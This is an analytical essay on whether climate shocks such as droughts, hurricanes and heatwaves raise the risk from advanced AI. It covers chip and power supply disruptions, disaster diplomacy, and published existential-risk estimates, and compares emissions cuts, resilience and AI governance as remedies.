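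Two episodes suggest that the American government can handle a disaster and AI policy at once. Hurricane Ian struck Florida on 28 September 2022, killed about 150 people and became one of the costliest storms in American history. Nine days later, the government announced sweeping restrictions on chip sales to China. In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene killed around 250 people, and another major hurricane hit Florida two weeks later. Biden and Xi reached their agreement on AI and nuclear weapons that November. These cases show that even very destructive storms need not stop major decisions about AI, but they can't settle the matter, partly because missed warnings are harder to see than decisions that went ahead.

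If the decisive years come around 2028, the third premise is therefore true only to a small extent. Climate stress would most plausibly damage the attention of a few leaders and the relationship between Washington and Beijing, but it has not yet clearly harmed either. The mismatch matters less if powerful AI spreads to more countries. India is a hot country with nuclear weapons that depends on the monsoon and has tense borders with Pakistan and China. It does not lead in AI today, but if the transition lasted until 2050, India could be building some of the most powerful systems in a much more dangerous climate.

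## Whether climate shocks could slow AI or bring states together

Climate stress might also make AI less dangerous. A drought that stopped chip factories could give safety researchers more time, and a disaster might make rival governments more willing to talk. The fourth premise, that climate stress makes AI more dangerous on balance, is false if such benefits match or outweigh the harm from distracted leaders and worse relations between great powers.

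### Taiwan's drought and the chip supply

AI developers need advanced chips, electricity and money, and bad weather can interrupt the supply of all three. Chips look the most vulnerable because so few places make them. Interconnected Risks' *Taiwan drought* reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, produced 92 per cent of the world's most advanced chips around the time of the island's 2021 drought. Chip factories need very clean water to rinse chemicals off the silicon. An average factory uses about 20,000 tonnes a day, as much as a city of 58,000 people, according to Barrett (2021), *Taiwan's drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use*.

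The drought followed a year without a typhoon reaching Taiwan, the first in 56 years. The government began rationing water in late 2020 and continued until heavy rain returned around June 2021. Reservoirs fell below 5 per cent of their capacity, and officials told chipmakers to use up to 15 per cent less water. TSMC brought in water by truck and said several times between February and May that production had not suffered. MSCI's *How Climate Change Affected Thirsty Chipmakers* (2021) also reports that the industry avoided cutbacks, helped by a government that seemed to put chipmakers ahead of farms and households. Farmers lost irrigation for more than 74,000 hectares of rice, about a quarter of the planted area.

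By contrast, *Water insecurity in semiconductor supply chains* (2026), a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, cites the drought as a case of local water problems interrupting chip supplies. The drought threatened supplies more than it interrupted them. The worldwide chip shortage of 2021 came mostly from rising demand. TSMC had reason to reassure its customers, but it could hardly have hidden a large loss of output from them.

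Taiwan could protect its chipmakers because they used only about 10 per cent of the island's water, while farms used 70 per cent. The margin is shrinking, since TSMC bought 71 per cent more municipal water in 2019 than in 2015. In May 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, was again wondering whether to use water trucks, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026). Heavy rain in June eased the problem, and the government says it has nearly completed its plans to link the island's reservoirs. Wei said TSMC's biggest shortage was of skilled people.

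### The quartz mines at Spruce Pine

Hurricane Helene threatened the chip supply at an earlier stage of production. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles made of extremely pure quartz, and the leading source is a group of mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. This quartz has no economic substitute for most uses, according to Goodin's summary for the US Geological Survey, *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (2025). Both companies that produce it there shut down on 26 September 2024. One, Sibelco, was operating again by 10 October, according to The Independent's *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene* (2024). The other restarted more gradually, but Goodin reports that both reached full capacity and resumed shipments in October.

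No chip shortage followed. The second company, The Quartz Corp, had enough raw quartz in Norway to keep its purification plants running, and several points in the supply chain held stocks of finished quartz (The Quartz Corp, 2024). The company had paid more attention to such reserves since the Covid pandemic. If stocks last three months, they can cover a two-week closure, but a six-month closure would leave customers without supply for three months. Damage to the plants was minor, so the episode doesn't show how the industry would cope if a storm destroyed them.

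China announced large quartz reserves of its own in 2025. Goodin's *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (2026) reports that early tests found this quartz 99.995 to 99.998 per cent pure, compared with more than 99.999 per cent at Spruce Pine. The Chinese quartz therefore has at least twice the impurities and is not yet a full replacement for Spruce Pine's.

### Heat, electricity and money

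Heatwaves are a more frequent problem, because they raise demand for air conditioning on grids that also supply data centres. In early July 2026 this demand nearly caused an emergency for PJM, whose grid serves 67 million people in the eastern United States and Virginia's huge cluster of data centres. The federal government had allowed PJM to make data centres switch to their own backup generators as a last resort. Conditions on the evening of 2 July "nearly compelled" PJM to do so, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). PJM warned large users that they might have to switch within 15 minutes, but ReliabilityFirst, which oversees the region's grid reliability, reports that PJM never required it.

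Even if PJM had used this power, the data centres could have kept running on diesel. Virginia has permitted more than 8,000 diesel generators at data centres in recent years (Wittenberg and Storrow, 2026, *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid*). Even without backup power, data centres would lose little working time to short shutdowns. Six hours offline on each of ten hot days would add up to 60 of the year's 8,760 hours.

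But pressure on the grid is growing. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* lists ten emergency orders for heatwaves between May and September 2026. PJM's expected reserve for that summer was 26 per cent in normal conditions but only 3.8 per cent in extreme ones.

Bad weather can also make data centres more expensive to build and insure. First Street, which models climate risk, found that 79 per cent of the world's data centre capacity faces an elevated risk from hazards such as floods, high winds and wildfires, according to The News International's *Europe's heatwave puts AI data centres under pressure* (2026). Severe weather has been the leading cause of losses on the American data centre projects that the insurer Zurich covers. But neither finding shows that the losses are large compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are investing. A worldwide recession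 would probably slow construction more than insurance premiums would.

A rough formula shows how far a loss of computing power would set AI back, assuming that computing power is what limits progress:

Delay in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ ln(g)

Here f is the share of computing power that a shock removes, g is the factor by which computing power grows each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. If computing power grows fourfold each year, roughly the rate at which the largest training runs have grown in recent years, losing a tenth of it would cause a delay of about four weeks, and losing half would cause a delay of six months. The drought, the hurricane and the heatwave do not seem to have come close to removing a tenth of computing power.

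### Would a delay make AI safer?

McAleese guesses that each year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point. At that rate, a four-week delay would lower it by less than a tenth of a point. Waiting also prolongs exposure to other risks that safe superintelligent AI could reduce. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the combined existential risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8 per cent this century, or 0.08 percentage points a year if spread evenly. A year's delay would therefore remove about twelve times as much risk as it added. The comparison would be less favourable to delay if the danger from biotechnology rose sharply in the next few years.

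A delay makes AI safer only if people use the time for safety work. Safety researchers also need chips and electricity to run experiments on the newest models. If a shortage slowed their work as much as everyone else's, powerful AI would arrive later but developers would be no better prepared. A company short of chips might even cut safety experiments first, because they bring in less money than new products.

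The cause of the delay matters too. McAleese worries about a "hardware overhang", an abundance of cheap, powerful chips that would let many more groups build superintelligent AI, including some too poor to employ a safety team. A drought that stopped chip production would not create an overhang, but a power shortage that left finished chips idle might, and developers could catch up quickly once the power returned.

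A long interruption to Taiwan's chip production would probably affect some developers more than others. American companies rely heavily on TSMC, while American export controls have pushed China to build up its own chip industry. If the interruption lasted months, the American lead could shrink, and developers have more reason to neglect safety when a rival is close behind. Governments might also keep scarce chips for their own companies, much as grain exporters ban sales abroad in a bad year. According to Barrett, the US government pushed harder for domestic chip production during the 2021 shortage, and Congress prepared to spend 50 billion dollars on it.

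A shortage could also slow only the most careful developers. If a government asked data centres to save power during a heatwave, companies that cooperated would lose ground to those that refused. An agreed pause would avoid much of this, because rivals would slow down together and could plan how to use the time. Delays as short as those weather has caused so far would not make AI much safer, and a delay long enough to help could easily start a dangerous competition for chips.

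### What disasters do for diplomacy

Disasters sometimes lead hostile governments to help each other, and researchers study the results as "disaster diplomacy". Ilan Kelman of University College London reviewed many such cases in *Disaster Diplomacy* (2012) and concluded that a disaster can speed up diplomacy that has already begun, but does not create lasting new diplomacy by itself. The disaster's influence typically lasts weeks or months, and then older disputes and domestic politics matter more.

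Greece and Turkey are the best-known example of states drawing closer after disasters. They came close to war over a pair of uninhabited islets in 1996. On 17 August 1999, an earthquake killed more than 17,000 people in north-western Turkey, and Greek rescuers quickly arrived to help. Three weeks later, an earthquake killed 143 people in Athens, and Turkish rescuers went there in return. That December, Greece dropped its opposition to Turkey becoming a candidate for EU membership.

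However, the two foreign ministers, George Papandreou and İsmail Cem, had already started working together that spring because of the war in Kosovo. Their officials opened talks on trade, tourism and other relatively easy subjects in July, before either earthquake. Public sympathy after the earthquakes made it much less risky for both ministers to go further. The two countries still didn't settle their dispute over the Aegean Sea, and Greek and Turkish warships collided during a standoff in August 2020.

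Hurricanes have done much less for relations between the United States and Cuba. After Hurricane Michelle struck Cuba in November 2001, the Cuban government declined American aid but asked to buy American food. Sales began within weeks and continued for years, because Congress had legalized them in 2000. Political relations did not improve, and when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the United States did not accept Cuba's offer of more than 1,500 doctors. The two countries agreed to restore diplomatic relations in 2014, after secret talks unrelated to any storm.

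Statistical evidence suggests a similar limit in civil wars. In *From Tremors to Talks* (2012), Joakim Kreutz found that governments and separatists were more likely to start talks or agree to a ceasefire after a natural disaster, but he found less support for an effect on full peace agreements. Even a brief ceasefire saves lives, but an agreement on AI would have to last much longer, because a state that stopped complying after six months might have used the time to catch up.

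The United States and China have helped each other after disasters too. China gave $5 million after Hurricane Katrina, and the United States sent two military aircraft with relief supplies after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. Neither gesture noticeably changed their relations. Both countries could have managed without the other's help, which limits the gratitude such aid can earn.

### How long unity lasted during Covid

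Covid was a better test of whether a shared danger unites rivals, because it threatened almost every country within a few months. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, he thought a clear and present danger would push national and party quarrels into the background. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he writes that people united to some extent at first, but divided along existing national and political lines as the crisis continued. He concludes that governments get only a few months of unity and need to use them well.

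Relations between the great powers got worse during the pandemic. In March 2020, President Trump called Covid the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the American army might have brought it to Wuhan. In April, Australia called for an international investigation into the origin of the virus, and in May China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley. Ord thinks the question of whether the virus escaped from a laboratory became caught up in mistrust between great powers. Covid should have been a favourable case for cooperation, so the worsening of relations suggests that a common threat is not enough by itself to overcome rivalry.

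Ord also mentions a more hopeful possibility, that repeated emergencies could help institutions keep their skills. He was disappointed by how the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention handled the pandemic, and one hypothesis is that they had lost their skills over decades without a comparable crisis. If so, frequent floods and heatwaves could keep governments practised at making fast decisions. But most of that practice would go to emergency managers, few of whom will ever have to judge whether an AI system is safe.

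### When a crisis leads to lasting reform

A disaster can improve government permanently if it leads to new institutions. On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke sea defences in the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people there. The government appointed a commission of experts within three weeks. Parliament passed a law in 1958 to close off several estuaries and strengthen the dikes, and the work continued until 1997. The country still sets legal standards for its flood defences and has a dedicated fund to pay for them.

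Covid killed many thousands of times more people, but it produced weaker reforms. Ord reports that spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Specialists in biological risks had expected an initial burst of spending and planned to protect it from later cuts, but by his account the burst never came. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. The United States, which was leaving the organisation, took no part.

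The size of a disaster therefore doesn't determine how much reform follows. Dutch engineers had been studying ways to close the estuaries, and the water authorities had centuries of experience and their own taxes. Nearly everyone agreed on the cause and the remedy, and the country that paid for the barriers got the protection. After Covid, people disagreed about where the virus came from and what governments should have done. Protection against the next pandemic also depends on other countries, so each government can hope that others will pay. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, but all seem relevant to AI, where experts disagree about the danger and each country fears losing out if it alone is cautious.

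Reforms also tend to address the danger that caused them. The Dutch flood led to sea barriers. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted two treaties on warning and helping each other in a nuclear emergency, and both the United States and the Soviet Union signed them. A deadly heatwave is likely to lead to better heat warnings but unlikely to lead to inspections of AI laboratories. It could help indirectly if it got states into the habit of cooperating, but an accident involving AI would be much more likely to lead to new AI rules.

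### Conditions for help or harm

The effect of a climate shock depends on its size, but larger shocks are not consistently better or worse. Stockpiles and ordinary budgets can absorb a small shock, so it may have almost no effect on AI. A medium one can take up leaders' time without persuading them to change course. Only a very large shock seems likely to slow AI by months or create a sense of shared emergency, but it would also give states the strongest reasons to keep scarce food and chips for themselves.

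Rivals are more likely to cooperate after a disaster when neither can easily blame the other. Nobody could blame Greece for an earthquake in Turkey, but climate disasters give rivals more to quarrel about. Although El Niño is also natural, governments can blame each other for their responses to it, such as banning rice exports or holding back river water. They can also argue about whose emissions caused the damage from warming.

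Relations before the disaster probably matter most. Greek and Turkish diplomats were already talking, so a few months of goodwill were useful to them. Goodwill could also help the United States and China if they had nearly finished an agreement on AI when disaster struck, because leaders could sign it while public sympathy was high. Without a draft, the goodwill would probably fade before negotiators had settled how to check compliance.

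Breaking off talks is also much quicker than building an agreement. China dropped its climate talks with the United States within days of Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, whereas preparing a serious treaty usually takes years. A shock that was equally likely to cause a quarrel or a friendly gesture would therefore do more harm than good on average. Most individual climate shocks will probably have no noticeable effect on AI. As long as the American and Chinese governments have agreed on so little, more of the shocks that do affect AI seem likely to increase the danger than to reduce it.

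## How large the effect is and what would reduce it

Even if climate stress makes AI more dangerous, this should change what people do only if the effect is large enough and they can influence it enough. The fifth premise is that both conditions hold. Several people have estimated how much climate change adds to existential risk in general, but their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and none isolates the risk that comes from climate change's effect on AI.

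### Published estimates

80,000 Hours puts the chance that climate change will directly cause human extinction at less than one in a million, and guesses that it adds about 1 in 10,000 to the risk of extinction from other causes. The direct figure has a reasonable basis in climate science. Even 13°C of warming, about the most that the organisation thinks could happen too quickly for people to adapt, would leave enough cool land and food for humanity to survive. The indirect figure has much less support. The organisation's profile says only that the indirect danger is at most "a few orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) above the direct one, and settles on a factor of a hundred. In 2022 the factor was ten, with the direct danger at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect danger at 1 in 1,000.

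Toby Ord's guess is higher. He told Wiblin and colleagues that climate change, as a risk factor, adds about 0.1 to 1 percentage points to existential risk over the next century, less than the one in sixty he attributes to war between great powers. His figure includes both the damage from droughts and storms and the benefit of freeing the diplomats and others who now work on climate change.

Ord came closest to giving a figure for how much climate stress adds to the risk from AI. He suggested that the stress from a middling amount of climate change might raise the largest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by a tenth. He puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent. If that already includes the extra tenth, the risk without climate change would be 9.1 per cent, and climate change would contribute 0.9 percentage points. The same calculation for engineered pandemics, which he puts at one in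 thirty, gives another 0.3 points. The total of 1.2 points exceeds the top of his own range for climate change as a whole. Ord was trying out numbers in conversation, so the tenth is better treated as an illustration than as an estimate.

The most detailed attempt at an estimate is *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a report that John Halstead first released in 2022 as research for the book *What We Owe the Future*. Halstead's best guess is a 1 in 100,000 chance that climate change leads to a great-power war that then leads to an existential catastrophe, and his pessimistic estimate is 1 in 1,000. He finds it hard to see how climate change could do much to cause a war between the United States and either China or Russia, so he attributes all of the risk in his model to wars between India and Pakistan or between India and China.

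Halstead expects American companies or the Chinese government to build the first transformative AI systems, so almost no war could add to the danger from AI unless it involved the United States and China. He calls climate change a "weak lever" on conflict between the two countries, and so on the danger from AI. He does not doubt that climate change increases that danger, because it will make some countries poorer and less stable, which probably means more wars, but he doubts that the effect is large.

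His pessimistic assumptions allow a rough calculation for AI. In this calculation, climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, civil conflict accounts for a fifth of the risk of war between the two countries, and such a war accounts for a tenth of the danger that great-power war adds through AI. Multiplying these fractions makes climate change responsible for 1/150 of that danger. If all of Ord's one-in-sixty estimate for great-power war came through AI, climate change would add 1 in 9,000, or about 0.01 percentage points.

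This figure may be too low because it counts only wars, and leaves out distracted officials and mistrust between Washington and Beijing that never leads to fighting. The figure also depends on economic forecasts. In models that add up the damage from 2.5°C of warming sector by sector, India's income per person in 2100 is 4 to 8 per cent lower than it would otherwise be. In a model based on how past weather affected growth, it is 50 per cent lower. Halstead trusts the smaller figures more, though he thinks they are somewhat too low. Even with the larger loss, Indians would be about nine times richer than today.

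80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a profile by Stephen Clare, covers only the last part of this chain. It estimates about a one in three chance of a great-power war before 2050, and a 0.05 to 2 per cent chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. Great-power wars have broken out about twice a century over the past 500 years. At that rate, there was a one in five chance of going 80 years without one by luck, so their absence since 1945 is only weak evidence that the danger has fallen. If climate stress were responsible for a twentieth of the danger from war, it would add 0.0025 to 0.1 percentage points to the risk of existential catastrophe in the next century.

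| Estimate | What it covers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction directly from climate change | under 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction through other risks that climate change worsens | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Halstead, best guess | Climate change, then great-power war, then catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead, pessimistic | The same | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ord | Climate change as a risk factor, next century | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
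| Ord | Great-power war as a risk factor, next century | 1 in 60 |

These figures differ partly because they cover different things. But all of them rest on personal judgement, and Halstead warns that there is almost no research on many of the steps he had to quantify.

### Objections to the estimates

When 80,000 Hours first published its figures for the direct and indirect danger, critics in online discussions objected that it gave no basis for the indirect one. Nothing about the direct danger shows how large the indirect danger is. For example, the fact that a heatwave cannot kill everyone on Earth is little help in judging whether a run of heatwaves could wreck a treaty.

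Defenders of low estimates replied that threats with larger direct effects usually have larger indirect effects too. An engineered pandemic capable of killing half of humanity would disrupt trade and politics far more than a few bad harvests would. They also argued that moderate warming might cost the world about 5 per cent of its output, roughly as much as bad housing regulation does, and that few people think bad housing regulation raises the risk of nuclear war.

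This is a good reason to expect pandemics to have serious side effects, but it doesn't justify any particular ratio for climate change. Lost output is also a poor guide to political damage, as Europe's long dispute over the asylum seekers of 2015 showed. The critics seem right that the 1 in 10,000 figure lacks support, though they had no better number.

A deeper objection is that nobody can estimate such risks one at a time, because separate estimates would miss the damage the risks do in combination. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected warming above 3°C, and that famine, extreme weather, war and disease could make each other worse. Beard and colleagues describe "global systems death spirals", in which failing ecosystems and failing societies speed up each other's decline. For example, a drought might cut a government's revenue so that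 it stops repairing flood defences and the next storm does more harm.

Burgess and colleagues replied to Kemp in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022) that climate research has, if anything, paid too much attention to extreme emissions. Kemp's side answered that a catastrophe does not require extreme emissions if society is fragile enough. Other sceptics say that this argument would also predict catastrophes that did not happen. World food prices roughly doubled between 2004 and 2011, and the world of 1980 was much poorer and less able to cope with disasters, but neither condition led to a spiral into catastrophe.

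The absence of a global spiral from the record is only weak evidence that the danger is small. If a spiral had a 5 per cent chance of starting in any given century, there would still be a 97 per cent chance of seeing none in fifty years. The record is also a limited guide to the present because trade and finance connect countries more closely now than they did in 1980. But the record doesn't show that the danger is large either, since it fits a one-in-a-million chance just as well as a 5 per cent chance.

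Ord's subtraction can still be used when risks interact, because the difference he measures includes every spiral the risk factor sets off. But that difference is hard to estimate, and people who model only one chain of events, as Halstead does, will probably underestimate it.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a catastrophe from AI is 8.5 per cent likely if governments and international agreements are sound, and 16 per cent likely if they are weak. Suppose also that climate stress raises the chance of weak institutions from 17 to 20 per cent. These four numbers are invented, but together they give a total risk of 10 per cent, the same as Ord's figure for AI. Climate stress then adds:

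Added risk = (20% − 17%) × (16% − 8.5%) = 0.03 × 7.5 points ≈ 0.2 percentage points

The exact result is 0.225 percentage points, or about 1 in 440. This is more than twenty times 80,000 Hours' guess for all the indirect effects of climate change, but within Ord's range. If the catastrophe were human extinction, it would amount to about 18 million expected deaths among people alive today, so even a risk this small can be worth a lot of effort to remove.

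The next table raises each number by a tenth and leaves the other three alone.

| Number raised by a tenth | Change | Added risk, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.23 |
| Chance of weak institutions with climate stress | 20% to 22% | 0.38 |
| Chance of weak institutions without it | 17% to 18.7% | 0.10 |
| Danger from AI with weak institutions | 16% to 17.6% | 0.27 |
| Danger from AI with sound institutions | 8.5% to 9.35% | 0.20 |

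The probabilities of weak institutions with and without climate stress matter most, because the result depends on the small difference between them. Nobody can measure either probability to within three percentage points, so a modest error could double the added risk or eliminate it. Their general level doesn't matter, so the result would be the same if climate stress raised the probability from 40 to 43 per cent.

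The size of the rise is also the number most open to reasonable disagreement. A rise of half a point would add 0.04 points of risk, while a rise of ten points would add 0.75. For an AI transition centred on 2028, half a point seems more realistic than three, because neither the American nor the Chinese government has clearly lost capacity through bad weather. If the transition lasted until 2050, three points or more would be easier to defend, because there would be much more warming and the transition might involve countries that are more vulnerable, such as India.

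Kemp and Beard are right that a small interaction can matter as much as the main effect. If climate stress also makes weak institutions slightly worse, so that the danger from AI when institutions are weak is 17 per cent instead of 16, the total risk rises to 10.2 per cent. The contribution of climate stress nearly doubles, to about 0.43 points.

Climate stress could also have a helpful effect that is just as important. McAleese guesses that each year of safety research lowers the risk by one point. If that is right, and climate stress delayed powerful AI by a month, the delay would cancel more than a third of the original 0.225 points. However, no weather disaster so far seems to have caused a delay that long.

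### What each remedy could remove

Cutting emissions can remove very little of the added risk in the next decade, because temperatures respond slowly. If climate stress rises in proportion to warming, even a steady fall in emissions to zero by 2050 would remove only about 3 per cent of the stress by 2035 (0.05°C out of 1.75°C) and 17 per cent by 2050. The cuts would remove more if damage rises faster than temperature, and less if much of the stress comes from El Niño.

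Resilience works sooner, since a government can fill a grain reserve in a year or two. Sometimes the prospect of a sale is enough to calm the market, as may have happened with Japan's rice stocks in 2008. The best time to buy the grain is after prices have fallen, which the World Bank expects in 2028.

Rules against export bans would require almost no spending and could prevent much of the harm from a poor harvest. But a government with hungry voters has a strong reason to break them, and trade disputes take years to settle. In 2022, members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to restrict exports of food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid. A wider promise among the main rice exporters would be more useful, but harder to obtain.

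Disaster finance gives a government money soon after a storm, so it doesn't have to borrow at the worst moment. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn interest in normal years but lose some or all of their money if a storm of a specified strength strikes. Jamaica's bond quickly paid out 150 million dollars after Hurricane Melissa, but the losses were several billion dollars.

Most of these measures would protect poor and middle-income countries, so they would do more to reduce hunger and debt than to reduce the danger from AI. A generous assumption is that a serious programme could remove 10 per cent of the added risk by 2028, 25 per cent by 2035 and 40 per cent by 2050.

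Direct work on AI governance could make weak institutions less dangerous. It includes hiring people who can test new systems, giving regulators the power to delay a release, and finding ways for rivals to check each other's promises. In the example, if this work lowered the danger under weak institutions from 16 to 15 per cent by 2028, the total risk would fall by 0.2 percentage points, nearly as much as climate stress adds. If it lowered the danger to 12 per cent by 2035, the total would fall by 0.8 points. Climate stress would then also add less than half as much as before, because the difference in danger between weak and sound institutions would be smaller.

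| Remedy | Risk removed by 2028 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | less than 0.002 points | 0.006 points | 0.04 points |
| Resilience | 0.02 points | 0.06 points | 0.09 points |
| AI governance | 0.2 points | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |

The figures for resilience and AI governance are assumptions, and the table keeps the contribution of climate stress at 0.225 points throughout, although it would probably grow by 2050. Even so, the ranking is hard to overturn. Resilience would match AI governance by 2035 only if AI governance had just a fourteenth of its assumed effect. Removing all climate stress, which is impossible, would cut the total danger from AI by no more than 2.25 per cent.

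This assumes that people know how to make AI governance work. A badly designed rule could slow only the most careful companies or provoke a rival into racing. Grain reserves are a much more familiar tool, and they would still feed people even if every assumption about AI were wrong.

### Direct threats and shared causes

80,000 Hours makes the case for working on AI directly. Its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, from October 2024, moved climate change out of its list of the most pressing problems. It argues that tackling a threat as directly as possible is usually best, especially if the indirect method already receives plenty of money. Annual spending on climate change had nearly doubled from about 640 billion dollars in 2019–20 to 1.265 trillion. Spending on reducing the risks from AI is now far above Ord's earlier estimate of 10 to 50 million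 dollars, since Britain's AI institute alone has had a bigger budget. But even if it were 5 billion dollars a year, climate change would receive about 250 times as much. The most useful projects in a well-funded field have often found money already, so an extra person or dollar tends to achieve less there.

Work on climate change may improve relations between great powers, and 80,000 Hours points out that better relations would also make it easier for them to cut emissions together. Improving relations between the United States and China would help with AI, nuclear weapons and climate change at once, and more directly than working on the weather's effects on those relations. Halstead reaches the same conclusion about preventing war. He recommends working on the most dangerous disputes and on the control of new weapons before working on climate change.

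The argument for addressing climate stress as a shared cause is that it worsens many threats, so reducing it would do more than lower AI risk. 80,000 Hours accepts this reasoning in general. For example, if several parts of a company are losing money for different reasons, its managers may do better to fix the company's culture than to deal with each loss. But 80,000 Hours thinks the reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, because humanity could die out in only a few ways and people can work on each of them.

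Ord's numbers support this reply. In the example, climate stress accounts for 2.25 per cent of the risk from AI. If it accounted for the same share of every existential risk, its total contribution would be 2.25 per cent of one in six, or about 0.38 percentage points. Counting the other threats therefore raises the benefit of removing climate stress by only about two thirds, because AI makes up so much of the total risk.

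The critics of 80,000 Hours also objected that direct work is not always effective. The outcome of the AI transition might depend entirely on relations between states in 2035, and technical safety research would then achieve nothing. But this would be a better argument for diplomacy than for climate policy, since most of what divides the United States and China has little to do with the climate. The shared-cause argument is stronger for people who already work on food security or disaster relief. They would lose years by changing fields, and their work may slightly reduce several dangers as well as saving lives now.

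Mitigation and resilience are also well justified without AI. 80,000 Hours cites one projection of 83 million extra deaths by 2100 with about 4°C of warming, against 9 million with 2.4°C. A government that cuts emissions to prevent these deaths gets any reduction in AI risk at no extra cost. But it would be a mistake to fund mitigation with money meant for AI safety, particularly if the decisive years for AI are close.

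Some measures could protect AI governance from climate stress without addressing climate change. A legislature could give its AI safety agency a budget for several years, so that a hiring freeze after a disaster would not leave the agency without staff. Ministers could authorize senior officials to stop a dangerous AI release while the ministers were dealing with a flood. The United States and China could agree in advance to continue talks on AI during a crisis over something else. These measures would be cheap compared with grain reserves or new power stations, and governments could put them in place before 2028.
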